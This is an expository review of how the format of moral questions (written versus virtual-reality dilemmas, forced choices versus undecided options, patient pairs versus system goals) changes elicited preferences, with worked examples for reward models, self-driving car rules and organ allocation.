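Suppose a developer treated each participant in the first footbridge study as an annotator comparing two acts, pushing and doing nothing. If a share p chooses pushing, the Bradley–Terry model sets the score of pushing minus the score of doing nothing at ln(p / (1 − p)). This difference is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 for the written judgments and ln(0.7 / 0.3) = +0.85 for the virtual acts. A reward model trained on the written judgments would therefore rank doing nothing above pushing, and one trained on the virtual acts would reverse that ranking. Keeping only the majority verdict would not prevent the reversal, because the majority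 also switches from doing nothing to pushing.

This is an illustration, since nobody trained a reward model on these data. It also treats "yes, pushing is acceptable" as a preference for pushing, though someone can think both acts are acceptable. The answers to "Would you do it?" are better suited to a comparison, and they differ even more between the two formats, at −2.20 and +0.85.

The same calculation for the other experiments gives a less dramatic picture:

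| Experiment | Chose sacrifice in writing | Chose sacrifice in VR | Score gap, writing | Score gap, VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students, footbridge | 20% | 70% | −1.39 | +0.85 |
| Francis and colleagues, public, footbridge | 10% | 63.3% | −2.20 | +0.55 |
| Terbeck and colleagues, footbridge | 29.8% | 43.3% | −0.86 | −0.27 |
| Patil and colleagues, lever | 76% | 95% | +1.15 | +2.94 |
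| Niforatos and colleagues, lever | 76.7% | 82% | +1.19 | +1.52 |

The order of the two acts reverses only in the experiments by Francis and colleagues. In the lever dilemmas, a model would score the sacrifice higher whichever format supplied the data, but the size of the score gap could differ greatly. The rise from 76 to 95 percent adds 1.8 points to the gap, nearly as much as the 2.2 points added by the footbridge's rise from 20 to 70 percent, because the formula stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent.

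The footbridge order reverses only if more than half of people push in VR, which is less certain than the gap between paper and VR. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about one time in nine. In the two 2016 studies combined, 33 of 50 people pushed, which is harder to attribute to chance, but fewer than half pushed in the study by Terbeck and colleagues.

What people did also doesn't show whether they thought it was right. In the interviews by Terbeck and colleagues, 7 of the 26 people who had pushed said they had made the wrong decision, compared with 1 of the 34 who had not. If a model were trained on the actions, those seven would count as support for pushing.

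### What produced the gap

Whether an act is acceptable and whether someone would do it are different questions. A person may think it permissible to push the man but know they could never do it, or think it wrong but expect to do it in a panic. In these experiments, though, the distinction explains little. Readers' answers to the two questions never differed significantly, and the footbridge experiments by Francis and colleagues found a large gap between writing and VR with either question.

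Time pressure is not an obvious cause either, because readers and people in VR both had ten seconds to decide. The instructions are a more serious problem. Readers were told that the stranger would die and the five workmen would live, while people in VR heard a voice that spoke of saving people and suggested the push. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased people towards saving the five, but argue that anyone looking at the scene could see that pushing meant killing the man. People may still have followed the voice's suggestion because it seemed to be expected. On the other hand, anyone in VR who hesitated for ten seconds counted as refusing, which made the gap smaller.

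Francis and colleagues favoured an explanation based on what people see, drawing on psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach value both to acts and to outcomes. On this account, a reader mostly thinks about how bad it is to push a man off a bridge, while someone in VR can see the five people who are about to die and gives the outcome more weight. The robotic arm experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because those students saw no victims and still chose harm more often than readers judged it acceptable. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe a more direct test by Maćkiewicz and colleagues. Their first experiment found the gap again, with 53 percent of people in VR pushing, compared with 18 percent who chose to in writing. Making the deaths of the five more vivid in a second experiment did not significantly change people's choices, which also counts against the visual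 explanation.

Another explanation, from the 2017 study by Francis and colleagues, is that people judge from a general point of view that follows social norms, but act from their own point of view and think more about the consequences for themselves. The interviews by Terbeck and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the readers talked more about consequences for themselves. But people may not know why they acted, and the researchers counted only the first reason each person gave.

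People in VR also know that they are not hurting anyone. The same is true of readers, but the written question is about a real man, while people in VR decide what happens to a computer-generated figure. Francis and colleagues found that people who played more video games were not significantly more likely to push. That doesn't settle whether people treat the VR dilemma like a game, because even someone who has never played one knows that the figure feels nothing. Another experiment by Niforatos and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that they do. Thirty other participants had to interrogate a bomber who had escaped from prison and was plotting another attack. On paper, none of them chose physical torture alone. In VR, where they played an agent dressed like an action-film character and torture instruments lay on the table, a third did.

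A clean comparison would vary only whether people see the scene. Everyone would face the same dilemma, hear the same recorded script, answer "Do you push him?" with the same joystick, have the same ten seconds, and know that doing nothing counts as refusing. One group would see the scene in the headset, and the other would see a blank screen. Both groups would be told either that the man is a computer figure or that they should decide as if he were real. If the gap remained, seeing the scene would be the cause. Further groups could watch the scene and only judge the act, to separate the effect of seeing from that of doing. Niforatos and colleagues came closest to this design, with the same people and nearly the same question in both formats, and found a difference of five percentage points. But they used the lever dilemma, so we can't tell from their result how much of the footbridge gap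 would remain under these controls.

### Whether virtual acts predict real ones

Terbeck and colleagues describe VR as a way to measure "actual behavioural responses", but only half of their VR participants said they would make the same decision in real life. Francis and colleagues are more cautious, and write in both 2016 and 2017 that they did not aim to predict real-life behaviour. None of these experiments followed the same people from a simulation to a real choice.

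The gap is in the same direction as in the mouse experiment but not the orphanage experiment, where real stakes made people less utilitarian. Since those two results conflict, matching one of them is weak evidence that virtual acts can stand in for real ones.

Pucci and Gagliardi discuss critics who doubt that participants experience these scenes as real. Participants are placed on a footbridge with no explanation of why they are there, and the idea of pushing comes from a disembodied voice instead of their own reasoning. More realistic scenes would address this objection but raise an ethical one. Some of these critics hold that it is wrong to put someone through an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to do so in reality. By that principle, a footbridge scene realistic enough to show how people would really act would be too traumatic to use.

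Researchers could avoid the conflict by simulating harms mild enough to inflict for real. For example, they could build a virtual copy of the experiment in which participants redirected shocks from two people to one, and put the same participants through both versions. If the same people redirected the shock in both, virtual acts would be useful evidence about real ones, at least for harms of that size.

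## What self-driving cars should do, asked in several formats

Self-driving cars already operate in some cities, and sometimes every way a car could steer puts somebody at risk. Researchers have asked millions of people what the car should do in such cases, using an online game, surveys, written stories, video clips and drives in virtual reality. Some have also turned the answers into rules that a car could follow, which makes it possible to trace a moral question through to the resulting rule.

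### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues presented in the journal *Nature* in 2018. Its main screen shows two possible outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and different characters die in each. Players click on the outcome they prefer. This is a forced choice, because there is no button for "neither" or "no preference". According to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), players in over two hundred countries made roughly forty million of these decisions, which form the largest public collection of human moral judgments.

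The characters differ in age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The scenes also vary in how many characters are in danger, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) report that players across the world preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also report the common criticisms that the dilemmas are simplistic and the setting is too much like a game.

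Researchers measure the strength of each preference with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) describes this as the difference between the probabilities of sparing two kinds of character. If players spared the young in 70 percent of otherwise equal cases and the elderly in 30 percent, the AMCE for age would be 0.4.

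An AMCE near zero is harder to interpret. Half the players might always save women while the other half always save men, or everyone might think sex is irrelevant and click at random. The AMCE is the same in both cases, even though the moral views are very different.

Researchers have since used the forced choice to evaluate AI models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios, had language models judge them, and calculated nine AMCEs for each model. A model counts as better "aligned" the closer these nine numbers are to the human ones. By this standard, a model that gave no weight to social status would be scored as less aligned if human players had favoured high-status characters even slightly.

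### From votes to a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the votes to build a rule for the car to follow. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 per voter, and described every outcome by 22 features. Two of the features are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. The other 20 count the characters of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs.

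From a voter's choices, the method estimates a list of weights, one per feature. It then averages the lists of all the voters into a single list w. Faced with a new dilemma, the car would describe each outcome by its features x and add up

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₂x₂₂

before choosing the outcome with the highest score. Suppose that sparing a child were worth 1.0, an adult 0.7 and a dog 0.1. Sparing two adults would score 1.4 and sparing a child and a dog 1.1, so the car would save the adults.

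The car always chooses the option with the higher score, however small the margin. If the average weight is 0.71 for a woman and 0.70 for a man, the car hits the man in every otherwise equal case, even though voters favored the woman only slightly.

It is hard to say how well such a rule represents the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues could not compare it with the voters' real collective decision, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would decide together about a new set of outcomes. They could check whether the averaged weights picked the same winner as the individual models they came from, but that check cannot show whether the voters would have answered differently if someone had asked them differently.

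Averaging causes problems of its own, which are easy to confuse with the effects of the question. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines what happens to minorities. In a simple geometric illustration of the problem, two unanimous groups have 70 and 30 percent of the voters, and their lists of weights have the same length but point 90 degrees apart. The average then lies about 23 degrees from the majority's list. If dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions, the minority gets its way in 23/90 of the disputed cases, or 26 percent. If the lists lie 150 degrees apart, so that the groups disagree about most dilemmas, its share falls to about one in eight. The minority's share is therefore smallest when the groups disagree most, however well the question is phrased.

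Developers also make decisions before anyone votes. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral*, a paper from August 2026, names three: which features go to a vote, which people vote, and how the question is framed. The Moral Machine is a good example of the first, because its voters could favour athletes only if the designers had included athletes among the characters.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving policy, the part of a system that picks the car's next action, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. All the preferences came from two people at a college, recruited because they had no formal exposure to Kantian or utilitarian ethics. According to the paper, its findings concern these two raters and not humans in general. The policy nominally had five actions, but the developers blocked braking and accelerating with a very large negative score. The car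 could therefore learn only to keep straight or swerve left or right, whatever the raters thought about braking.

### Adding a third and a fourth answer

A forced choice can make a minority's preference look like everyone's. Suppose 70 of 100 players think a car should ignore a person's sex, and click at random when they have to choose between a man and a woman. The other 30 want to save women. On average the woman gets 65 votes and the man 35. The AMCE is 0.3, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 0.6 points, and a car that always saves the person with the higher score saves the woman every time, though 70 percent of the players wanted it to ignore sex. A player's random clicks could in principle reveal the indifference, but 14 answers are far too few to estimate 22 weights.

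Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pressed this objection against the Moral Machine in 2020. When they let people say that the car should treat lives equally regardless of gender, age or status, respondents overwhelmingly did so. Defenders of the forced choice can answer that a car without brakes still has to go somewhere, so "treat them equally" must mean something like tossing a coin or staying in lane. But a developer could put those rules to a vote too.

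Another approach is to ask people what they can accept as well as what they prefer. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) work out how a society could combine the two kinds of answer. Depending on what people accept, the society might consent to all, some or none of the options. They show that preferences alone are not enough, because without information on acceptance, an existing method for protecting minorities can select a single option that nobody accepts, even when almost everyone accepts almost all the others. Players of the Moral Machine never said which outcomes they found acceptable, so anyone who wanted to apply a method that needs this information would have to decide for them.

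*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest recent test of added options, though the test does not involve cars. Choi and colleagues wrote 307 dilemmas, each with a two-option and a four-option version. About half were drawn from film plots, and the rest were about situations an AI system might face. The third option was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The fourth reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in a new principle or someone the original options overlooked. Five people judged each four-option dilemma, and Choi and colleagues recorded which answer was most popular.

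The compromise won in about 36 percent of the dilemmas and the reframed option in 25 percent, so an option missing from the two-option version won in 61 percent. Because two of the four options were new, random choices would have produced about 50 percent. The result is clearly above chance, and most of the excess comes from the compromise.

This may not carry over to crashes. In the film-plot dilemmas about safety and security, participants rarely chose the added options, and Choi and colleagues suggest that people want a decisive answer when safety is at stake. They also warn that instructions stressing feasibility and conflict resolution may have favoured the compromises.

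The values behind the choices changed less than the choices themselves. Choi and colleagues had a language model sort the selected options into 16 kinds of value. Among people judging the film plots, wisdom changed the most, rising 5.8 percentage points, while justice fell by 3.7 and truthfulness by 3.5. In the AI dilemmas, freedom rose by 4.5 points, and protection and justice each fell by 3.9. These shifts are noticeable across 16 categories, but the overall set of values stayed largely the same.

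Fifteen language models took the same test. They picked the added options in 41 percent of the dilemmas where humans had written them and in 82 percent where GPT-5 had. The human figures were 60 and 62 percent. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, when developers let a model do the comparing, changing who writes the options could change the training data even if the instructions stay the same.

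Adding an option can also reverse the order of the original two. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to longer lists does not allow for this. If 60 percent prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, and a compromise then gets 40 percent of the vote, the formula predicts 36 percent for A and 24 percent for B. But if the compromise draws only people who had reluctantly chosen A, then A drops to 20 percent, B stays at 40, and a model trained on the longer list would rank B above A.

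There is some evidence that people reconsider the old options when they see a new one. Choi and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci on the trolley dilemma, in which people became much less willing to divert the trolley onto someone else when they could also sacrifice themselves. They also cite a study of a war dilemma in which 71 percent of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once.

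### Reading about traffic, watching it and driving in it

Crash dilemmas don't seem to show a gap between formats like the one between the written and virtual footbridge dilemmas. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues presented crash dilemmas as text, as desktop video and in immersive virtual reality, and found no significant differences in whom people sacrificed, according to Cecchini and colleagues. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the formats are equivalent.

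In a larger simulator study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people drive a virtual car towards computer-generated figures in two lanes. Nearly all the drivers spared the larger group. When one adult stood in one lane and two or six stood in the other, 182 drivers did so, and with one against four, 177 did. Drivers also tended to hit the older of two figures, which matches the Moral Machine results.

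Some influences are easier to study in a simulator than with written questions. Faulhaber and colleagues included kneeling adults to check whether drivers spared children only because they were small. Drivers still favoured the children, but they hit standing adults more often than kneeling ones. Posture therefore seems to have affected their choices, although few people would name it as a moral principle. Placing the single adult on a pavement had surprisingly little effect. Most drivers would mount the pavement to save a larger group, and they did so most consistently when the group had three or more people.

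Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that the results could guide the programming of self-driving cars. Their experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether people chose differently in the simulator than they would have in text. The results also don't establish that cars should do what drivers do. They note that German law forbids weighing one human life against another, which a car would be doing if it copied these drivers.

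Most driving involves no such choices. Cecchini and colleagues used stories about ordinary traffic instead. In one, a mother is driving her child to school when a light turns yellow. She is either caring or abusive, she either stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and the trip ends either safely or in a minor collision. In another, a man is taking a cat to the vet. All the drivers were human, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about self-driving cars.

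The participants were 457 professional ethicists: 231 read the stories and 226 watched them as computer-generated videos. Each rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was in two stories, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings differed as follows:

| Change in the story | Effect in text | Effect in video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
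| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

The effect of character grew from 0.50 standard deviations in text to 1.88 in video, while the effect of a collision shrank from 0.99 to a negligible 0.07. Readers thought better of drivers who broke the traffic rule, whereas viewers thought better of those who obeyed it. Anyone who pooled the two groups would find an average effect of 0.14 and might conclude that ethicists don't care about traffic rules.

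Scoring rules fitted to each column would rank some drivers in opposite orders. Suppose a caring mother stops at the light and has a minor collision, while an abusive mother speeds through and arrives safely. If the effects add up, the abusive mother scores 2.3 points higher in the text ratings, but the caring mother scores 5.3 points higher in the video ratings. No one has trained a car on these numbers, but differences this large mean the format could determine what the car learned.

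There are good reasons to doubt the reported sizes. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar group of academics found no such reversal for traffic rules, and Cecchini and colleagues admit they have no compelling explanation for it. The analysis excluded 339 of the 796 participants, mostly because their answers were incomplete or suspiciously uniform. The videos also opened with striking scenes of cruelty, so viewers may have been reacting to the staging. Videos that showed the abuse briefly and spent longer on the collision might have produced different results.

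In a second study, 146 students watched 15 clips each on a 360-degree screen. Character again mattered most, adding 3.27 points to the students' personal ratings, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rule and 0.73 for avoiding a collision. The greater immersion may have had little to do with the return of common sense about traffic rules, because this study had no text group, used students instead of ethicists, and added three new stories.

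### Approving of a car and buying one

People can judge a self-driving car as citizens, as drivers or as customers. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but were less willing to buy one.

The wording of such a survey shows the change of role. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reproduces one to give to language models. In its scenario, you and a family member are driving over a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can swerve into the river, killing you both, or stay on course and kill all 20. The first question asks which action is more moral. The second asks for a rating from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (save as many lives as possible). The survey then asks how likely you would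 be to buy a car programmed to stay on course.

Someone can consistently say that swerving is right and prefer a car that stays on course, just as someone can think a tax is fair and still hope to avoid it. But the two answers would lead a developer to build different cars, and calling both "human preferences" hides that conflict. Answers to a purchase question also reflect factors unrelated to ethics. A person who distrusts all self-driving cars will give any of them a low number, so researchers have to ask about both kinds of car and compare the answers. And because respondents don't buy a car, their answers are hypothetical choices, not revealed preferences.

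In another part of the simulator experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues, drivers could save a group of people on the road by steering over a cliff. They did so most consistently when the group had five or more members, and about half were willing to do it however small the group. This is weak evidence against the reluctance of customers in Bonnefon's study, because the drivers were in no real danger. Some participants also said that the car was too slow to kill anyone, so they may have thought they were choosing between their own death and other people's injuries.

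A milder change of perspective had a smaller effect. Cecchini and colleagues asked their students how acceptable they personally found each driver's conduct and how acceptable it was for society. The personal ratings averaged 5.69 and the social ratings 5.18. Among the ethicists, the two ratings were so closely related that the researchers merged them.

### Lopsided questions and close ones

The smallest difference in this case was the effect of medium on life-and-death crashes, probably partly because people largely agree about them. When about 95 percent of drivers spare the larger group, a new format would have to change nearly half of all decisions to reverse the majority. People agree much less about what to do at a yellow light on the way to school, and their judgment may depend more on what stands out in the story or video. That would fit the idea of constructed preferences, though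 the strange result for traffic rules needs to be replicated before it can be treated as strong evidence.

Changing the answer options can change the result a lot without changing anyone's opinion. The 70 imaginary players who wanted the car to ignore sex are a clear majority when they have a button for that view. If the button is missing, their votes just add noise to the preferences of the other 30, and collecting more votes of the same kind from new players would only measure those preferences more precisely.

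## Who should receive a donated organ

Far more patients need a donated organ than there are organs available, so somebody has to decide who comes first. Researchers have proposed learning how to prioritize patients from the public. They show people pairs of hypothetical patients who need the same kidney, ask which should get it, and fit a model to the answers. The model can then rank real patients.

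Most of these models work like the voting rule for self-driving cars. They give a weight to each feature of a patient, such as years of life gained or number of dependent children, and rank patients by their total scores.

An early example is Rachel Freedman and colleagues' work on kidney exchanges, which they first presented in 2018 and published in full in 2020. In an exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them, and a computer searches for the best set of swaps. Freedman and colleagues used people's judgments to break ties between patients.

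A related format already shapes American policy. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials set the weights in the score that ranks patients for lung transplants. Participants compared pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and said which should count for more if all else was equal. Officials are considering the same kind of score for heart transplants.

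### The same patients, ten times over

A ranking learned from people's answers is only useful if they would give much the same answers on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers were stable by questioning the same participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features so that participants would not recognise the repeated pairs.

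Three of the six pairs were easy, and over 99 percent of answers favoured the same patient. The other three involved trade-offs. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours.

People almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. On the pairs that divided them, they departed from their usual choice 10 to 14 percent of the time. Tossing a coin at each of 20 showings would give about 41 percent, so the answers were far from random. Still, only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of two studies never changed their answer to any of the six pairs, and some chose each option equally often on a pair.

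Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency. In the larger study, a window prompted people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, because people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People were least consistent when the weights fitted to their answers gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

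The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this. If a person picks one patient over another 86 percent of the time, the formula gives the two patients a score gap of 1.8 points, smaller than the gap for an easy pair. Wavering over close pairs is therefore not a fault in the data, but it becomes a problem when a developer wants to model one person and asks each question once, because a single answer cannot distinguish a firm preference from a leaning. It matters less for a model of the whole public, as long as people's changes in opposite directions cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' answers, not of the totals.

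The result also affects comparisons between formats. If a person picks the first patient 86 percent of the time, two separate answers will differ 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). An experimenter who asks the same people about a close pair in two formats should expect about 24 percent of the answers to change even if the format has no effect.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 82.7 percent of the pairs, and models of different people agreed on 77.7 percent. Part of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, the models from different sessions agreed only 89.3 percent of the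 time. If real people's rules are about as easy to learn as that one, their inconsistency accounts for roughly 7 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement between models of the same person.

### Second thoughts or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Participants departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

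The average hides large differences between people. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were. The 147 people who were stable on both relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave them.

These differences affected how well a model could predict people's choices. The researchers trained a separate small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers left out of the training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but it predicted every group's choices less accurately than the individual networks did.

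Part of the 16-point gap follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question both ways. In a more informative test, they trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. For three of the four sessions they trained on, errors in the unstable group became more frequent as more questions separated the test from the training. Noise alone would not make errors more frequent over time, so something in the way these people decided had changed within two weeks.

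The people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features for each of 60 pairs. A developer would want to follow a real change of mind and ignore fatigue, but cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

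### A wish that no single pair can show

Some apparent inconsistency may come from the question rather than the person. In the experiment with real electric shocks, many participants who switched in the second round wanted to spread the pain, a goal that made sense only when both rounds were considered together. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, work out what happens when a researcher asks someone with such a goal about one case at a time.

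Here, a "priority" is anything a person wants from a decision rule. Some priorities apply to each case separately. Someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible can decide which of two patients should get a kidney without considering what happens to other patients. Other priorities concern the whole rule, such as giving each group a proportional share, making sure nobody does too badly in the long run, or treating similar patients alike.

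Their simplest example has two recipients and two goods, which could be two groups of patients, A and B, and two kidneys. A rule can give both kidneys to A, give both to B, or split them in either of two ways. An egalitarian wants a split. A researcher asks her which group should get the first kidney, without saying where the second will go. She should say A if the second is going to B, and B if it is going to A. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, her egalitarianism favours neither group, and any other preference, however slight, will settle her answer. If her sister is in group A, she leans towards A for the first kidney and again for the second. A learner that treats the two answers as independent concludes that A should have both kidneys, even though she wanted a split.

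Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence from such a priority cancels out completely, its importance affects pairwise answers only by making them noisier or less noisy overall, so asking more questions would not help. A passionate egalitarian and someone who barely cares about equality would look the same if their other preferences matched.

The same thing could happen with age. Imagine a woman who wants patients over 60 and patients under 60 to receive equal shares of the available kidneys. She also slightly prefers whoever would gain more years of life. When she sees an older and a younger patient, she doesn't know which group has received more kidneys so far, so her wish for equal shares doesn't consistently favor either one. The younger patient would typically gain ten more years, and she picks that patient 55 times out of 100. When both patients are in the same age group and one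 would gain ten more years, she also picks that one 55 times out of 100.

A Bradley–Terry model can fit all of this with a weight of 0.02 for each year of life gained and a weight of zero for age, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)) is about 0.55 for a ten-year difference. The zero weight implies that age does not matter to her. The learner then ranks patients by score, so the patient who would gain more years always gets the kidney, however small the weight. If the younger patient would gain more years in 95 of every 100 mixed pairs, the younger patient gets the kidney in all 95, whereas she wanted that number to be 50.

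In this example, the woman answers carefully and the model fits her answers perfectly. Some of the damage comes from the ranking, which turns a slight leaning into a fixed order, as it did for the self-driving car. A lottery with odds of 55 to 45 would come much closer to what she wants.

The example also assumes that she treats all the possible rules for other patients alike, but real people may have a particular rule in mind. If she believes that hospitals already favour the young, she might pick the older patient in most pairs to restore the balance, and the learner would send nearly every kidney to older patients. A developer could prevent this by telling respondents which patients received the previous hundred kidneys, but their answers would then apply only to that situation.

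Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair distribution and equal treatment. But their own result is mathematical, and they did not measure how often such priorities distort real participants' answers.

Forced answers can also hide a conflict between priorities that do apply to single cases. Flanigan and Si show this by totalling the considerations for each option separately. Suppose the total is 0.48 for one patient and 0.43 for the other. The person choosing has strong reasons on both sides and feels torn. In another pair, the totals are 0.06 and 0.01, and the person hardly cares who gets the kidney. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference, which is 0.05 both times, so it treats the two pairs as the same.

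Some evidence suggests that people do feel torn. Flanigan and Si reviewed transcripts of 20 people each talking through three choices about who should get a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and one who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### Letting people toss a coin

The obvious remedy is to let people say they are undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30 percent of their answers.

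The less popular patient in each pair received 17 percent of the votes in the forced group. That share would have been about 23 percent if people without a preference had picked at random. Discarding the coin flips doesn't reproduce the forced result either, because it leaves the less popular patient with 11 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when they had to choose. Forcing a choice therefore made the public look more united than it was, consistently in favor of the more popular patient.

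The effect is clearest when the patients are almost the same. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced choices would always rank the heavier drinker second because of one drink a week, even though most people would have given both patients an equal chance, which a hospital could easily do.

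How a developer should treat the undecided answers depends on what people mean by them, and people seem to mean different things. In a second experiment, 132 participants judged 40 pairs each with the coin available, and 26 of them never used it. For each of the others, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of when the person flipped the coin. For 29 people, the best fit was that they flipped it when the two patients seemed about equally deserving. For 22, it was that they flipped it when both patients had a strong claim, even if one claim was stronger. For another 30, the best fit was a general-purpose neural network, which doesn't show why they flipped the coin. Counting every coin flip as a tie would misread many of these people.

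Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much an "undecided" button could improve learning. In one, simulated people who were undecided but had to answer picked the patient most like themselves. The learned rule still did well on average, losing 2.6 percent of the difference between the best and the worst choice, but it lost 39 percent in its worst decision. In another simulation, people could report that they were undecided. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a learner that allowed only decisive answers. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the pair is close to the tipping point, which narrows down the weights considerably.

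Real people may benefit less from the undecided button. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, while real people might press the button to save effort. The learner also chose its own questions, which made the undecided answers more useful. The simulations included only priorities that apply to single cases. If the woman who wants equal shares pressed the button for every mixed pair, her answers wouldn't show whether she wanted a balance or didn't care about age.

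A model can learn to use an undecided option from the human answers it is trained on. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues first gave kidney choices to language models from 2024 and 2025, which rarely flipped the coin even when the instructions allowed it. They then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 answers from the second experiment by McElfresh and colleagues. None of the four flipped the coin before this training, but all did in a substantial share of cases afterwards. Models trained on the forced answers had no coin flips in their training data, so here the answer options offered to people affected what a model learned.

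The models learned to flip a coin instead of picking a patient, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the participant had picked a patient, and they failed to flip a coin in more than 75 percent of the cases where the participant had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ in when they flip a coin and the models' input described the patients but did not identify the participant.

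### Asking about the whole system

Another remedy is to ask people about the goals of a transplant system instead of about individual patients. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a question such as "patient A or patient B?" confuses means with ends. In their view, people know what they want the system to achieve, and a computer is better at working out which allocations would achieve it.

Their participants compared pairs of summaries of how the American heart transplant system might perform. Each summary covered six outcomes, including the average distance a heart travels. In one comparison, option B added 10.4 years of life per donated heart, against 9.7 for option A, and had a much better survival rate among patients still waiting. But B gave transplants to 57.2 percent of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 62.6 percent under A. Participants could prefer A, prefer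 B or say it was too close to call.

After each answer, the program discarded the sets of weights that the answer ruled out and chose the next question to narrow down the rest. It needed about 40 questions per person on average, and between 17 and 74 for the 26 people who finished. The average weight across these people was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.35 for the four other outcomes combined.

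Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted total and tested it in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95 percent of the best possible total, calculated as if the future were known. Current US policy achieved 66 percent.

The questions account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92 percent without any questions. That accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement over current policy. The questions mainly made the policy fairer. Compared with the simple policy, the learned policy raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8 to 66.2 percent, but gained about a tenth of a year less life per heart.

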